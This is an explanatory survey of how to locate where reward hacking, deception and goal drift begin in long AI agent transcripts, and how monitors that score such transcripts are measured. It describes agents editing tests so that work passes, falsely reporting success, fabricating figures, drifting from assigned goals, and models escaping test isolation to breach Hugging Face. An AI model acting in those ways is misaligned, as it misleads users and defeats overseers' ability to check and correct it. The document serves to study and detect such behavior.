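# Locating the onset of misbehavior in long agent transcripts

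## Agent transcripts and why the starting point matters

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task by repeatedly choosing an action, such as running a command or editing a file, and reading the result. The software around the model usually records the instructions, any reasoning the model wrote down, every action and every result. This record is the transcript, which many papers call a trajectory or a trace. Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury (2026), in *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment*, note that agents fixing reported software issues often take more than 40 steps. The transcript of a long task can exceed 100,000 tokens (the word fragments in which language models read and write), and most of it is irrelevant to any particular failure. An auditor who learns that a run went wrong still has to find the point in the transcript where the problem started.

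### A short run that goes wrong

In a hypothetical example, a user asks a coding agent to fix a function that counts the days between two dates, and adds that the project's 20 tests should pass afterwards.

| Step | What the agent does | What comes back |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Lists the project's files | File names |
| 2 | Opens the date function | The code |
| 3 | Runs the tests | 17 pass, 3 fail |
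| 4 | Corrects the leap-year rule | File saved |
| 5 | Runs the tests | 19 pass, 1 fails |
| 6 | Rewrites the time-zone handling | File saved |
| 7 | Runs the tests | The same test fails |
| 8 | Opens the test file and notes in its reasoning that it has permission to change it | The test code |
| 9 | Changes the answer the failing test expects to the wrong answer the function gives | File saved |
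| 10 | Runs the tests | 20 pass |
| 11 | Writes a usage guide, with examples copied from the function's output | File saved |
| 12 | Tells the user that it fixed the bug and that all 20 tests pass | The run ends |

Each row is a step, which consists of one action or message by the agent and the result it received. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) divides a step into a thought, an action and an observation, and numbers steps from 0, so step 9 here would be step 8 there.

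Up to step 7 the agent does honest work, some of it good. Step 9 is reward hacking, which means meeting a task's measured criterion without achieving the task's purpose. The user wanted a correct function, but the agent changed the tests used to measure correctness.

Step 12 is deception, which means leading someone to believe something that the agent's own record shows to be false. *AgentDecept* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of agents doing everyday office and shopping tasks, checks an agent's report against what the agent had seen and done by that point. By that standard, the sentence in step 12 would be deceptive in two ways. "Fixed the bug" is false, and "all 20 tests pass" is true but hides why the last test passes. *AgentDecept* does not consider the agent's intent, whereas *DecepEval* (2026) counts misrepresentation as deception only when it serves the agent's objectives.

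Goal drift, in which an agent moves away from its assigned goal over a run, is harder to trace to a single step. *Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (Arike et al., 2025) includes cases where an agent pursues another goal as a means and then departs from its original course. Something like that happens here. Passing the tests began as evidence that the function was correct and became the agent's goal, but the shift could have happened anywhere between steps 7 and 9.

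The onset of a misbehavior is the first step at which it is present under a stated definition. A run can have a different onset for each kind of misbehavior. Here, reward hacking begins at step 9 (or step 8, if the definition counts the remark about permissions), and deception begins at step 12.

A monitor is any program or model that reads a transcript and scores it for misbehavior. It might be one line of code that flags every edit to a test file, or a language model with a page of instructions. *A pipeline for transcript analysis using Inspect Scout*, a guide from the UK AI Security Institute, calls such programs scanners and advises checking a subset of their results against ground truth before relying on the rest.

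### What the onset adds to the verdict

If the user learns only that the run was bad, the safe response is to discard all of it, including the correct leap-year fix at step 4. Knowing the onset lets the user keep the earlier work and distrust what depends on the edited test: the clean result at step 10, the usage guide at step 11 and the report at step 12. The usage guide is the worst of these because it looks harmless and repeats the wrong answers. In real runs, the gap between the onset and its visible effects can be much longer. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a set of 1,794 annotated coding runs in which the first error typically came early and its symptoms appeared only much later. Those were ordinary errors, so this finding is at best a hint about how long after a reward hack its effects might appear.

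Knowing the onset also helps the user decide where to start a rerun. In *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026), agents managed a fictional hedge fund with orders to maximize profit. Recent models mostly held to that goal under pressure, but when they took over from a weaker agent that had already drifted, with its history in context, they often adopted the drift instead of correcting it. If that carries over to coding, restarting the invented run at step 11 with the old record still in context would be a poor idea.

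Locating the onset also helps identify the trigger, which tends to come just before it. In the invented run, the trigger is a test that still failed after an attempted repair, next to a file the agent could edit. Gomez (2026), in *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?*, gave eight models nine programming problems whose checking code was defective. The models hacked in 23.6% of runs, compared with close to zero on nine problems with sound checkers. When the agents had a tool for reporting the defect and a written policy against tampering, the rate fell to 5.3%. An operator could not have identified the broken checkers from an overall rate of bad runs.

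A similar pattern appeared in a real incident in July 2026, when OpenAI models undergoing internal cybersecurity tests got around the controls that isolated them from the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company's models had never solved 198 of the 898 test tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on a message board they had improvised.

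Knowing where the misbehavior began also helps the operator see what to fix. Luo, Luu and colleagues (2026), in *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents*, audited 3,810 passing runs at the data company Scale AI and traced each confirmed hack to the opening that allowed it. Often this was the project's version history, which still contained the reference solution. When they fixed these openings, blocking the exact route in the transcript was not enough, because the same protected information could still be reachable by another.

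The last use is to work out when an alarm could have stopped the run. OpenAI had monitors that read agents' written reasoning but did not run them on these tests. It later calculated that its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. Staff would still have had to act on the alert. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a security tool raised an alert on June 27, and that the staff on call decided the evaluation could continue.

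### Looking back and watching live

Retrospective location looks similar to live detection, but it has much more information to work with because it uses the whole transcript, including the ending, rather than only the steps so far.

At step 9, a live monitor sees an agent edit a test file, which programmers often do for good reasons. A retrospective reader also sees step 12, where the agent fails to mention the edit, and that omission makes step 9 look much worse. The live monitor could wait for the same evidence, but waiting increases detection delay, the number of steps between the onset and the alarm. An alarm at step 12 has a delay of three steps, and by then the user is reading the false report.

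An auditor reading a transcript in hindsight needs to track when the agent learned each fact. Zhang and colleagues treat the result of code executed at one turn as known to the agent only from the next turn on. Without such a rule, an auditor could accuse an agent of hiding something it had not yet seen.

Researchers usually simulate live monitoring by replaying old transcripts. In *Beyond Suspicious Steps* (2026), the monitor reads one more step at a time, and an alarm at any step flags the whole run. *CatchBench* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) cuts runs at 25%, 50% and 75% of their length and tests whether failure is already visible. Zhao, Li and colleagues note that nobody watching a live run knows how long it will be, so success at the 25% mark doesn't translate into an alarm at a known time. *HACKTRACE* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) instead scores a step while the agent is still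 writing it, using the numerical states that the model computes as it generates code.

### Counting hits and false alarms

In a hypothetical set of 1,000 transcripts, 20 contain reward hacking. A monitor flags 16 of those 20 and 98 of the 980 clean ones, 114 in total.

Recall is the share of bad transcripts that the monitor catches, here 16 of 20, or 80%. The false-alarm rate is the share of clean transcripts that it flags, here 98 of 980, or 10%. This rate can also be calculated per step, which gives a different number, so a reported rate is of little use without its unit. Precision is the share of flags that are correct, here 16 of 114, or 14%, so the auditor wastes time on about six flags in seven. Many papers combine precision and recall into F1, which is twice their product divided by their sum, here 0.24.

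If 500 of the 1,000 transcripts are bad instead, the monitor makes 400 correct flags and 50 false ones at the same recall and false-alarm rate. Its precision rises to 89% only because more of the transcripts are bad.

All these figures depend on the score at which the monitor raises an alarm. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, avoids choosing one. It is the chance that a randomly picked bad transcript scores higher than a randomly picked clean one. Say two bad runs score 0.9 and 0.4, and three clean runs score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. That makes six pairs. The bad run wins five of them, losing only 0.4 against 0.6, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. In general, with $n_+$ bad runs scoring $s_i$ and $n_-$ clean runs scoring $s_j$,

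$$\text{AUROC} = \frac{1}{n_+ n_-}\sum_{i}\sum_{j}\phi(s_i - s_j),$$

where $\phi$ is 1 for a positive difference, ½ for a tie and 0 otherwise. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Jiang and colleagues compute it separately for each programming problem and then average, so that a monitor earns nothing for knowing which problems are easy to cheat on.

Because AUROC compares pairs of one bad run and one clean run, it doesn't depend on how rare bad runs are. *Performance metrics in machine learning* (2026) demonstrates this by repeating every clean case 99 times, which leaves AUROC unchanged but lowers average precision, a summary of precision across thresholds. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) tested monitors on agents attacked by an outsider, not on ordinary failure or reward hacking. One monitor had a respectable AUROC of 0.879, but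 with attacks in 2% of runs and the threshold set to catch about 80% of them, its precision was 0.076, or roughly 12 false alerts for every true one.

Finding the risky step is harder than judging whether the run is unsafe. *HINTBench* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) is a test built from 596 safe and unsafe transcripts, averaging 24 steps. The unsafe ones contain acts such as booking a hotel when the user had asked only for a comparison, with no attacker involved. The collection excludes harmless bugs. On the synthetic transcripts that make up most of the set, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 reached an F1 of 80 (out of 100) at separating safe from unsafe runs. It reached only 59 at naming the risky steps, even when answers could be off by up to three steps; trained people reached 90. On partial transcripts, with the unsafe ones cut off just after the first risky action, the best model reached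 64 at separating safe from unsafe runs. The drop from 80 to 64 partly reflects a different mix of transcripts, not just the difficulty of judging unfinished runs, since half of the partial transcripts were unsafe, compared with three quarters of the whole ones.

### Failure and misbehavior

Most methods for locating a step come from research on debugging agents that failed to complete their tasks. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) states the usual problem as finding the decisive step, the one that introduced the failure. *Who Broke the System?* (2026) defines the decisive step as the earliest step at which replacing only that step's action with the ideal one, then letting the run continue from there, turns failure into success.

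Applied to the invented run, the definition fails in one of two ways, depending on how success is measured. If success means passing the project's tests, the run succeeded, so there is no failure to reverse and no decisive step to find. If success means passing a hidden set of sound tests, the run failed, but the search leads to an honest mistake at step 6 or earlier, where a better repair would have made the run succeed. Doing the right thing at step 9 would also have made it succeed, but step 9 is not the earliest such step.

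Hacks can be common in runs that pass. Luo and colleagues compared Anthropic's models on SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark of software repair tasks, using only tasks that all the compared models had passed. They confirmed hacks on 73% of these tasks for Claude Fable 5, though a later comparison put its successor, Fable 5.1, at 11%. A method that accepts only failed runs would have examined none of these runs. Worse conduct can even earn a higher score. When Zhang and colleagues asked agents to return a cabinet and forward the return label to a friend, the label file was unreadable. One agent reported this to the user. Another wrote its own "return label", emailed it, reported success, and received the higher task score. *Willful Disobedience* (2026) also found milder breaches in runs with perfect outcome scores, where agents had skipped procedures that their instructions required.

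An agent can also try to cheat and still fail. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) therefore sorts runs both by whether the model tried to overwrite the tests and by whether its solution is correct, and the runs with tampering include both correct and failing solutions. Jiang and colleagues also separate attempts from successes when they label data for training a monitor. If an agent deletes one failing test and another still fails, a label based on successful cheating marks the run as clean. They label the attempt instead, which they found substantially improved detection.

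The failure literature is still useful for finding misbehavior, because its methods deal with long records, sparse labels and causes that lie far from their effects, and an auditor looking for a reward hack faces all of these. Its accuracy figures may not carry over, though. In tests by Zhao and colleagues on 126 failed runs, two recent models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5, named the decisive step about half the time. Finding a reward hack could be easier than that, because an edit to a test file is conspicuous, or harder, because the agent may have reason to hide it. A judge that simply looks for errors is unlikely to settle the question. *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (Shen, Tang and colleagues, 2026) found that, of the newest language-model judges, one marked mistakes in eight out of ten successful runs and another in all ten.

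## What counts as the onset of misbehavior

A monitor's answer can only be judged against a labelled step, so whoever labels the transcripts has to define the onset first. Six candidate definitions appear in published work or follow directly from it. In the invented coding run, the onset is step 6, 8, 9 or 12, depending on the definition.

### Six definitions applied to one run

A run is a sequence of steps $x_1, \dots, x_n$, where step $i$ contains the action $a_i$. Under each definition, the onset is the smallest $i$ that meets a condition.

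*Reward Hacking Challenges Oversight of Autonomous Research Agents* (Huang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) places the onset at the first recorded step that shows a tendency to exploit the evaluation instead of solving the intended task. In the coding run, that is step 8, because of the agent's remark about permission. The label therefore depends on what the agent happens to write down. Without the remark, the onset of the same conduct would be step 9.

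A stricter labeller would wait for a prohibited act. If $F$ is the set of forbidden actions, the onset is

$$\min\{\,i : a_i \in F\,\}.$$

That puts the onset at step 9 if someone has forbidden edits to the tests. The user in the example never did, so on a literal reading the run has no onset.

Real instructions have the same gap. *BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026) gave agents three kinds of machine-learning task, each with a planted shortcut that raises the score on a public test set but fails on a hidden one. The instructions forbade editing the evaluator or the data and allowed the test answers to be used only for scoring. In one task, the same users or devices appeared in both the training and test data, and the shortcut was to average the known training values for each user or device. This broke none of those rules. Half of the runs had an extra instruction that ruled out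 gains from this kind of overlap, so the shortcut was prohibited only in those runs.

The reverse also happened in a task whose labels were coin flips. Agents often read the test answers directly and used them to compare candidate models. Prasad and colleagues told their judges (language models that read the evidence from each run) to count this as reward hacking only if the exploit carried through to the submitted solution. By that standard, the agent in the coding run could avoid a reward hacking label by restoring the test file before it finished.

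Definitions from failure research look for the cause of a bad outcome, and the agent's intentions play no part in them. To state the decisive step formally, let $Z(\tau)$ be 1 if run $\tau$ succeeds and 0 if it fails, and let $\tau^{(i)}$ be the run that results from replacing $a_i$ with the ideal action and continuing from there. For a failed run, the decisive step is

$$\min\{\,i : Z(\tau^{(i)}) = 1\,\}.$$

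Judged by sound hidden tests, the onset is the time-zone repair at step 6. But an ideal action at step 3, after the agent had read the code, could have fixed every fault at once. The onset therefore depends on how much the imagined correction is allowed to fix, and labellers who don't settle this beforehand will probably disagree.

Yeh, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success*, object that annotators cannot obtain the ideal action or regenerate the run from it. Their alternative, also for failed runs, requires the step to be wrong given everything before it, because it contains a hallucination (something the model made up), makes a faulty tool call or fails to deal with a tool's error. The error must also go uncorrected and contribute to the failure.

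The first such step in the coding run is again the failed repair at step 6. The edit at step 9 might not qualify, since the tool call worked as intended. A labeller also can't apply this definition during the run, because a later correction would remove the label.

El Hamraoui, Jose and colleagues (2026), in *A Graph-Based Reinforcement Learning Framework for Structured Drift Diagnosis and Recovery*, start from the fact that an agent can do a job properly in many ways. They compare the run with a set $\mathcal{G}$ of all task-faithful courses. The comparison covers only what the agent read from its environment and what it changed there, and it ignores differences such as the order of independent reads. Drift begins when the run stops matching any course in the set. Their formal conditions can hold at several steps of one run, because a shorter stretch of faithful work also satisfies them.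 A version that gives a single answer is

$$\min\{\,i : \text{no course in } \mathcal{G} \text{ matches } x_1, \dots, x_i\,\}.$$

Step 8 is no longer a candidate under this definition, because a careful engineer would open the test file too. The onset is step 9 if $\mathcal{G}$ includes courses with an honest failed repair, and step 6 if it includes only flawless ones. If it also includes courses in which the agent edits a test and later restores it, the run doesn't leave the set until it ends at step 12. The definition is attractive because it needs no list of prohibitions, but someone has to decide what belongs in the set, and that decision largely determines which step counts as the onset.

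The last definition puts the onset at the first irreversible act. El Hamraoui and colleagues call a change irreversible if nothing available to the agent at recovery time can restore the previous state. Step 9 is reversible because the agent had opened the test file at step 8, so the old answer is in the transcript. The report at step 12 is irreversible, if a message counts as a change, because the user can't unread it. El Hamraoui and colleagues use this distinction to choose a response. If the agent only read things after the onset, it can restart from an earlier point, with a warning if the trigger is still there. If it did something irreversible, a human has to step in. The first irreversible act is very late for an onset, but an alarm has to come before it to be useful.

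| Definition | Onset in the coding run | What the labeller needs |
|---|---|---|
| First visible tendency to exploit | 8 | The agent's recorded reasoning |
| First prohibited act | 9, or none if no rule protects the tests | A list of forbidden acts |
| Decisive step | 6 or earlier, or none if the visible tests decide success | The result of a corrected run |
| First uncorrected contributing error | 6, or none if the visible tests decide success | The whole run and a verdict of failure |
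| First step off every task-faithful course | 9, but 6 or 12 with a different set | A set of acceptable courses |
| First irreversible act | 12 | Knowledge of what can be undone |

For an auditor looking for reward hacking, steps 8 and 9 are the useful answers, and a labeller can record both. A monitor that flags step 6 has usefully identified what led to the reward hacking, but a developer who treats that step as the misbehavior will fix the wrong thing.

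### When one step is not enough

Suppose the agent had also got the leap-year rule wrong at step 4, before the time-zone error at step 6. If the agent repeats the other mistake on the rerun, correcting either step alone won't save the task, so the run has no decisive step even though both steps caused the failure. Yeh and colleagues give this as a reason to label a set of steps, here 4 and 6. Step 4 is the earliest in the set, but calling it the onset would wrongly suggest that the error at step 6 grew out of it.

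Misbehavior can also stop and start again. El Hamraoui and colleagues describe runs in which an agent drifts, does a few steps of proper work and drifts again. A single onset marks only the first episode, so a list of episodes is a more accurate label for these runs. A search backwards from the end may also stop before it reaches the first episode. Their recovery tool walks backwards from a suspected step and stops after enough consecutive aligned steps. If one aligned step were enough, a search from step 12 of the coding run would stop at step 10, where the agent only runs the tests, and never reach the edit at step 9. They require a longer streak for this reason, but the tool is still built on the assumption that drift never pauses once it has begun.

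The onset is even harder to locate when misbehavior is gradual. In the coin-flip task, no honest method can be expected to beat 50% accuracy. The agent's instructions are to change its solution, score it on the public test set and keep whatever improves the score. An agent that does this often enough will find a version that beats 50% by luck, even though each attempt follows the instructions and no single attempt is the hack.

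Two judges agreed that 41 runs of this task contained reward hacking. The passages they cited as evidence covered a median of 52% of the run, compared with 31% across flagged runs of all three tasks. Coverage measures how much of the run the judges cited, which isn't quite the same as how long the misbehavior lasted. Even so, labeling only one step would leave out most of the evidence they cited.

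An interval is the better label when misbehavior builds up, because the onset then depends on where the labeller sets the threshold. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) labelled onset with a range, though for the steps of training a model rather than the steps of an agent's run. They rewarded a small model partly for a planted quirk, such as praising its own answer or using a particular format. They tracked the gap between the rigged score and a clean one, and how often the quirk appeared in high-scoring answers. For each of 12 pairs of thresholds, they found the earliest training step at which both measures passed their thresholds. They used the most common result as the reference onset, and the earliest and latest results as its range.

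For self-praise on one dataset, the onset was step 478, with a range of 478 to 492. For the format quirk, which the model picked up slowly, the onset was step 301, with a range of 301 to 443. One detector placed the onset of the format quirk at step 383, so its error is 82 steps if the label is the single reference step and zero if the label is the range. A wide range reflects the uncertainty about the onset, but it is also easier for a detector to hit, so a detector's score means little unless the width of the range is reported with it.

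In the coding run, a sensible interval would start at the first sign of the misbehavior and end at the first step with no reasonable innocent explanation. That gives steps 8 to 9 for reward hacking and steps 7 to 9 for goal drift. When an agent deletes a file it was instructed to leave alone, a single step is better than an interval because the onset can be located exactly.

### Visible intentions and hacked results

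Huang and colleagues observed onsets in individual runs. They studied 57 runs in which nine models had hacked research tasks without being told to. For each run, a language-model judge looked for the onset, quoted the supporting text and recorded whether an observation or the agent's own reasoning accompanied the onset.

The judge found an onset in 51 of the 57 runs. The median onset was 71% of the way through a run's steps. One onset fell in the first third of its run, 20 in the middle third and 30 in the final third. The judge tied 27 onsets to something the agent had observed, such as exposed test answers or a lax scoring rule, and 24 to recorded reasoning.

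This looks different from ordinary coding failures, where the first error typically came early. A late onset would also be convenient because it leaves more honest work to keep. But the runs were short, with a median of eight recorded steps. In an eight-step run, 0.71 is the sixth step, and moving the label by one step changes the position by 14 percentage points. The definition of onset also matters in runs this short. In the coding run, step 8 is at 0.64, in the middle third, and step 9 is at 0.73, in the final third. It is still unknown whether reward hacking also starts late in runs of several hundred steps.

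If transcripts leave out the reasoning, some of the 24 onsets tied to reasoning would presumably move to a later action, and others might disappear. The evaluator had classified the six runs without an onset as reward hacking, but the judge could not locate where it began. An accuracy figure based only on the other 51 runs would leave out what may be the hardest cases.

Prasad and colleagues measured how often agents reveal in their prose that they know about the shortcut, but for whole runs rather than individual steps. Across seven agents, the judges found reward hacking in 57.1% of their decisions, and both judges flagged the same 681 runs. Another language model then read what the agents had written in those runs.

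| What the agent's prose showed | Share of the 681 runs |
|---|---|
| Named the shortcut and presented it as a success | 42.7% |
| Called the method invalid, leaky or otherwise questionable | 16.6% |
| Raised only general concerns about overfitting or generalization | 33.0% |
| Showed no awareness | 6.8% |
| Contained no usable prose | 0.9% |

The first two rows add up to 59.3%. Prasad and colleagues also report 92.4% for any awareness, which includes the general concerns. That figure seems generous, since worrying about overfitting is routine in machine learning and doesn't show that the agent had noticed this particular shortcut. On the narrower count, about four in ten hacked runs contain no specific statement that a labeller could date.

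The models most often expressed satisfaction with the shortcut. DeepSeek V4 Pro presented it as a success in 77.9% of its hacked runs and questioned it in 1.1%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 questioned it in 34.7% but still submitted the hacked solution. Kimi K2.5 showed no awareness in 16 of its 34 hacked runs. A monitor that flags a hack only once the model admits it would perform very differently on these three models, for reasons mostly unrelated to what they submitted.

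Prompts can also change how agents describe a shortcut, even when the agents still take it. In 238 matched pairs, the agent hacked both with and without an extra instruction about valid results. With the instruction, the share of runs that presented the shortcut as a success fell from 55.5% to 36.6%, and the share that called it invalid rose from 9.7% to 26.5%.

This is a reason to mark the onset at the act and record any stated intention separately. The figures can't show whether the intention came first, because they count a remark in an agent's closing summary the same as one made before its first edit.

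### Goal drift as an amount

Research on goal drift mostly measures how far an agent has moved from its goal, and neither of the main experiments labels an onset. In *Technical Report*, four models from 2024 each managed a simulated stock portfolio, with one step per trading quarter. Each model was assigned a goal, such as minimizing the emissions of the companies in the portfolio, and faced a competing goal, such as profit. In one setting, the agent received emails and news articles over 30 quarters that contained arguments for the competing goal but no orders to change course. In another, the agent first followed instructions to pursue the competing goal as a means to its assigned goal, then had ten quarters to return to the assigned goal. Each experiment used 20 random seeds.

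The main score compares a test run with a baseline run that has no such pressure. If $\phi$ is the share of the available budget that the agent put into stocks that serve its goal, over the whole test phase, then

$$\text{drift} = \max(0,\ \phi_{\text{baseline}} - \phi_{\text{test}}).$$

Under pressure, drift scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 when the goal was profit and from 0.25 to 0.37 when it was low emissions. Those agents' instructions merely stated the goal, and more forceful wording significantly reduced drift in every case. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially when it had first pursued the other goal for at least 16 quarters. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored zero on this measure in all 240 runs, including some where that first phase lasted 64 quarters.

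The score adds up a whole phase, so it can't show when drift began. Suppose two agents have the same budget every quarter and a baseline share of 1. One invests perfectly for 24 quarters and then puts everything into the wrong stocks for six. The other puts a fifth of its money into the wrong stocks in all 30 quarters. Both score 0.2. The first clearly began drifting in quarter 25, while the second drifted from the start, or never drifted if the threshold is loose enough to allow a fifth.

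*Technical Report* plots the score as if the run had ended at each quarter, which seems closer to what an auditor needs, but the curves are averages over the 20 seeds. Averaging 20 abrupt changes that happen at different times produces a smooth slope, so a gradual curve is weak evidence that any one agent drifted gradually.

A second score covers drift through inaction, where an agent returns to its original goal but fails to sell the stocks it bought while pursuing the other goal. These scores were consistently higher than those for active drift. An omission has no first act to label, so the closest equivalent is the first quarter in which the agent should have sold the stocks and could have. The experimenters can identify that quarter because they set when the first phase ends, but most real transcripts have no record of when the agent was supposed to act.

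*Inherited Goal Drift* uses almost the same simulation but scores each quarter $t$ separately:

$$GD_t = 0.5 - 0.5\left(\frac{B_t^{\text{goal}} - B_t^{\text{other}}}{B_t^{\text{total}}}\right),$$

where $B_t^{\text{goal}}$ is the money in stocks that serve the assigned goal, $B_t^{\text{other}}$ the money in stocks that work against it and $B_t^{\text{total}}$ the total budget. An agent with 70% in the right stocks and 30% in the wrong ones scores 0.3. The score falls back to zero if the agent recovers, which a running total would hide.

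An auditor could use this to date the onset, for instance to the first quarter with a score above 0.1. The newer models stayed at zero for 30 quarters apart from minor fluctuations, so the rule would also need a minimum time above the threshold to avoid counting a brief fluctuation as the onset of drift. The score can change only in quarters when the agent invests, since other quarters repeat the last value. The published curves are averages over ten runs and have no onset labels.

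In the handover experiments, newer models took over after GPT-4o mini had drifted for 30 quarters. Over the next ten quarters, Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash generally moved further from the goal, while GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini kept to it. In a harder version, the first agent had spent 32 quarters on another goal and then failed to return properly to the original one. Only GPT-5.1 consistently reached zero drift within ten quarters of taking over. Most of the other models identified the right goal and invested new money correctly but kept the old holdings, which is another case of drift through inaction.

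Such a run has two defensible onsets: GPT-4o mini's first departure from the goal and the new model's first failure to correct it. The second can come no earlier than quarter 31. An auditor looking for the cause needs the first onset, while a developer assessing the new model needs the second, so the label should name the agent as well as the step. How much of the departure agents inherit also depends on the setting. In a simulated emergency room, where agents prioritized a queue of patients, most of the newer models recovered after the handover.

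### Deception labelled round by round

*LH-Deception* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) simulated an AI worker doing 14 linked tasks for an AI supervisor, mostly as a consultant to a startup. The worker had up to three attempts at each task. On about half the tasks, an event such as investors threatening to withdraw their money added pressure.

After the run ended, a third model, OpenAI's GPT-5, audited every round with access to the full history. It recorded whether the worker had deceived the supervisor by falsehood, concealment or evasion, and rated the severity from 0 to 4. Its instructions were to flag a round only if the worker plausibly meant to mislead for advantage, so an innocent arithmetic mistake did not count.

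Across 11 models with 20 runs each, the average share of deceptive rounds ranged from 21% for Claude Sonnet 4 to 79% for DeepSeek V3-0324. These rates don't show when in a run the deception occurred. A model that deceives in every round of the second half has the same rate as one that deceives in every second round throughout.

In their case studies, Xu and colleagues describe chains of deception that build up over one or two rounds. In one, Qwen3-235B cited files from earlier tasks without saying where they came from, which they consider careless but not deceptive. The supervisor approved the work. In the next round, the model attributed a customer-loss figure of 33% to a file that did not contain it. By the auditor's standard, the onset is the invented figure. A labeller looking for the first visible tendency might choose the previous round, but loose citation is so common that this would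 probably produce many false onsets.

Deception can also surface well after the pressure that prompted it. For four models, Xu and colleagues compared their usual auditor, which read the full history, with one that read only the step after each event. The full-history auditor reported deception rates 2.4 to 12.6 percentage points higher, or 7.1 on average. Some of the extra cases were omissions or delayed falsehoods several turns after the event. Part of the gap may reflect which rounds each auditor saw, but the result is still a reason not to search only next to an obvious trigger.

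The round labels give an onset for every deceptive run, the first flagged round, but Xu and colleagues don't report how these onsets were distributed. Onsets extracted from the labels are likely to be noisier than the rates. On 155 rounds from ten runs, the auditor and human annotators reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.73, a respectable level of agreement beyond chance on a scale where 1 is perfect.

A human expert also reviewed one 16-round run in full and disagreed with the auditor once. The auditor flagged a proposed threshold as an invented fact, but the expert considered it a harmless suggestion. A false flag like that changes the run's deception rate by only one round in 16, but an early one can move the onset by ten rounds. For onset labels, human review is therefore most useful on the earliest flag in each run and the rounds just before it, rather than on a random sample.

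## Turning a transcript into a sequence of measurements

Statistical methods can't work on text directly. They need numbers in order, so for a run with steps $x_1, \dots, x_n$ someone has to choose a measurement $m$ that gives

$$z_i = m(x_1, \dots, x_i), \qquad i = 1, \dots, n.$$

In the coding run, the number of failed tests is 3, 1, 1 and 0 at steps 3, 5, 7 and 10, which looks like honest progress. The number of edits to test files is 0 through step 8 and 1 at step 9. The second count identifies the exact step of the reward hack, but only because whoever chose it already knew what kind of hack to look for. The more general signals below require less foresight but are harder to interpret.

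| Signal | Access needed | Could reveal | Tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action metadata | The log of tool calls | Edited tests, deleted files, use of forbidden data | False statements |
| Text embeddings | The transcript's text | Goal drift that changes the subject of the work | Misbehavior on the usual subject |
| Token probabilities | Probabilities from the agent's model | Guessing or hesitation | Confident misbehavior |
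| Internal activations | A model's weights | Deception or hacking before it shows in the text | Kinds of misbehavior unlike the training examples |
| A judge's suspicion score | The text and a capable model | Anything the judge's instructions describe | Whatever the text doesn't show |

### What each signal measures

Action metadata is the easiest signal to collect. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) lists timestamps, token counts and error codes among what logs often contain alongside tool calls. *Beyond Resolution Rates* (2026), a study of why coding agents succeed or fail, uses fixed text-matching rules to turn each action and its result into one of 13 symbols, such as P for a clean edit and Vf for a failed test run. Those rules would label both the honest leap-year fix at step 4 and the edited test at step 9 as P. *What Resolve Rate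 Hides* (2026) also records each action's target, such as a file path, which is enough to tell the two edits apart.

A text embedding is a list of numbers that represents a passage's meaning, so passages on similar subjects get similar lists. *TripletAD* (2026) turns each step, including its result, into 384 numbers and looks for a step where researchers injected a failure. Scoring a step takes 0.17 milliseconds once the embedding exists, but each type of agent needs its own detector. *Recursive Governance* (2026) embeds only the agent's stated reasoning. It treats a large, sustained shift in these embeddings as grounds for a review, not as proof that the agent's actual reasoning has changed.

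Token probabilities measure how sure a model was of what it wrote. Before each token, the model assigns a probability $p_k$ to every candidate, and the entropy is

$$H = -\sum_k p_k \log p_k.$$

Entropy, computed with natural logarithms, is 0.69 when the probability is split evenly between two tokens and 0.06 when it is split 99 to 1. A step usually has many tokens, so their entropies need averaging. *TRACER* (2026) first drops structural and function words because they dilute the average.

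The evidence for this signal is poor, and most of it concerns task failure rather than misbehavior. In *Last Step Matters* (2026), the entropy of the last step predicted failure with an AUROC from 0.42 to 0.86, depending on the model and benchmark. Even the direction of the signal varies. Across the 500 coding runs in *How to Speculate about Uncertainty in Agentic Coding?* (2026), the signal correlated with failure in one direction while the agent reasoned and in the opposite direction while it wrote the action, so averaging over both can cancel it out. In *AlphaDiana* (2026), the relationship between entropy and wrong answers changed with the software around the model.

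*CURA* (2026) tests whether an agent's claim to have finished a task was true, which is closer to deception. The best measure based on token probabilities scored 0.687, lower than several signals that only recorded what the agent did. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) gives a likely reason, which is that entropy can be high at a safe step, such as when several actions are equally good, and low at a step that is wrong. For example, an agent that has decided to edit a test may be certain about how to do it.

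Internal activations are the numbers that a model's layers compute as it processes each token. A probe, which is a small classifier trained on these activations, can score every token. Jiang and colleagues use probes to score code as the agent writes it. This normally requires the agent's own weights, but Zhang and colleagues replay complete transcripts through an open model, GLM-4.7-Flash, and train probes for falsification, concealment and equivocation on its activations. When another model wrote the transcript, such a probe can use only the information that the open model extracts from the text.

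Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *Proactive Monitoring and Mitigation of Reward Hacking in Recursively Improving AI*, built their detector before their coding model had learned to hack, using example texts from another model. After further training had made hacking common, the detector separated hacking tokens from others with an AUROC of 0.995. This overstates how well it would locate an onset, because they left out passages in which the model only considered a hack, and those are often the hardest to assign to a point in the transcript. They also tested it on 553 answers to single programming problems, not on long agent runs.

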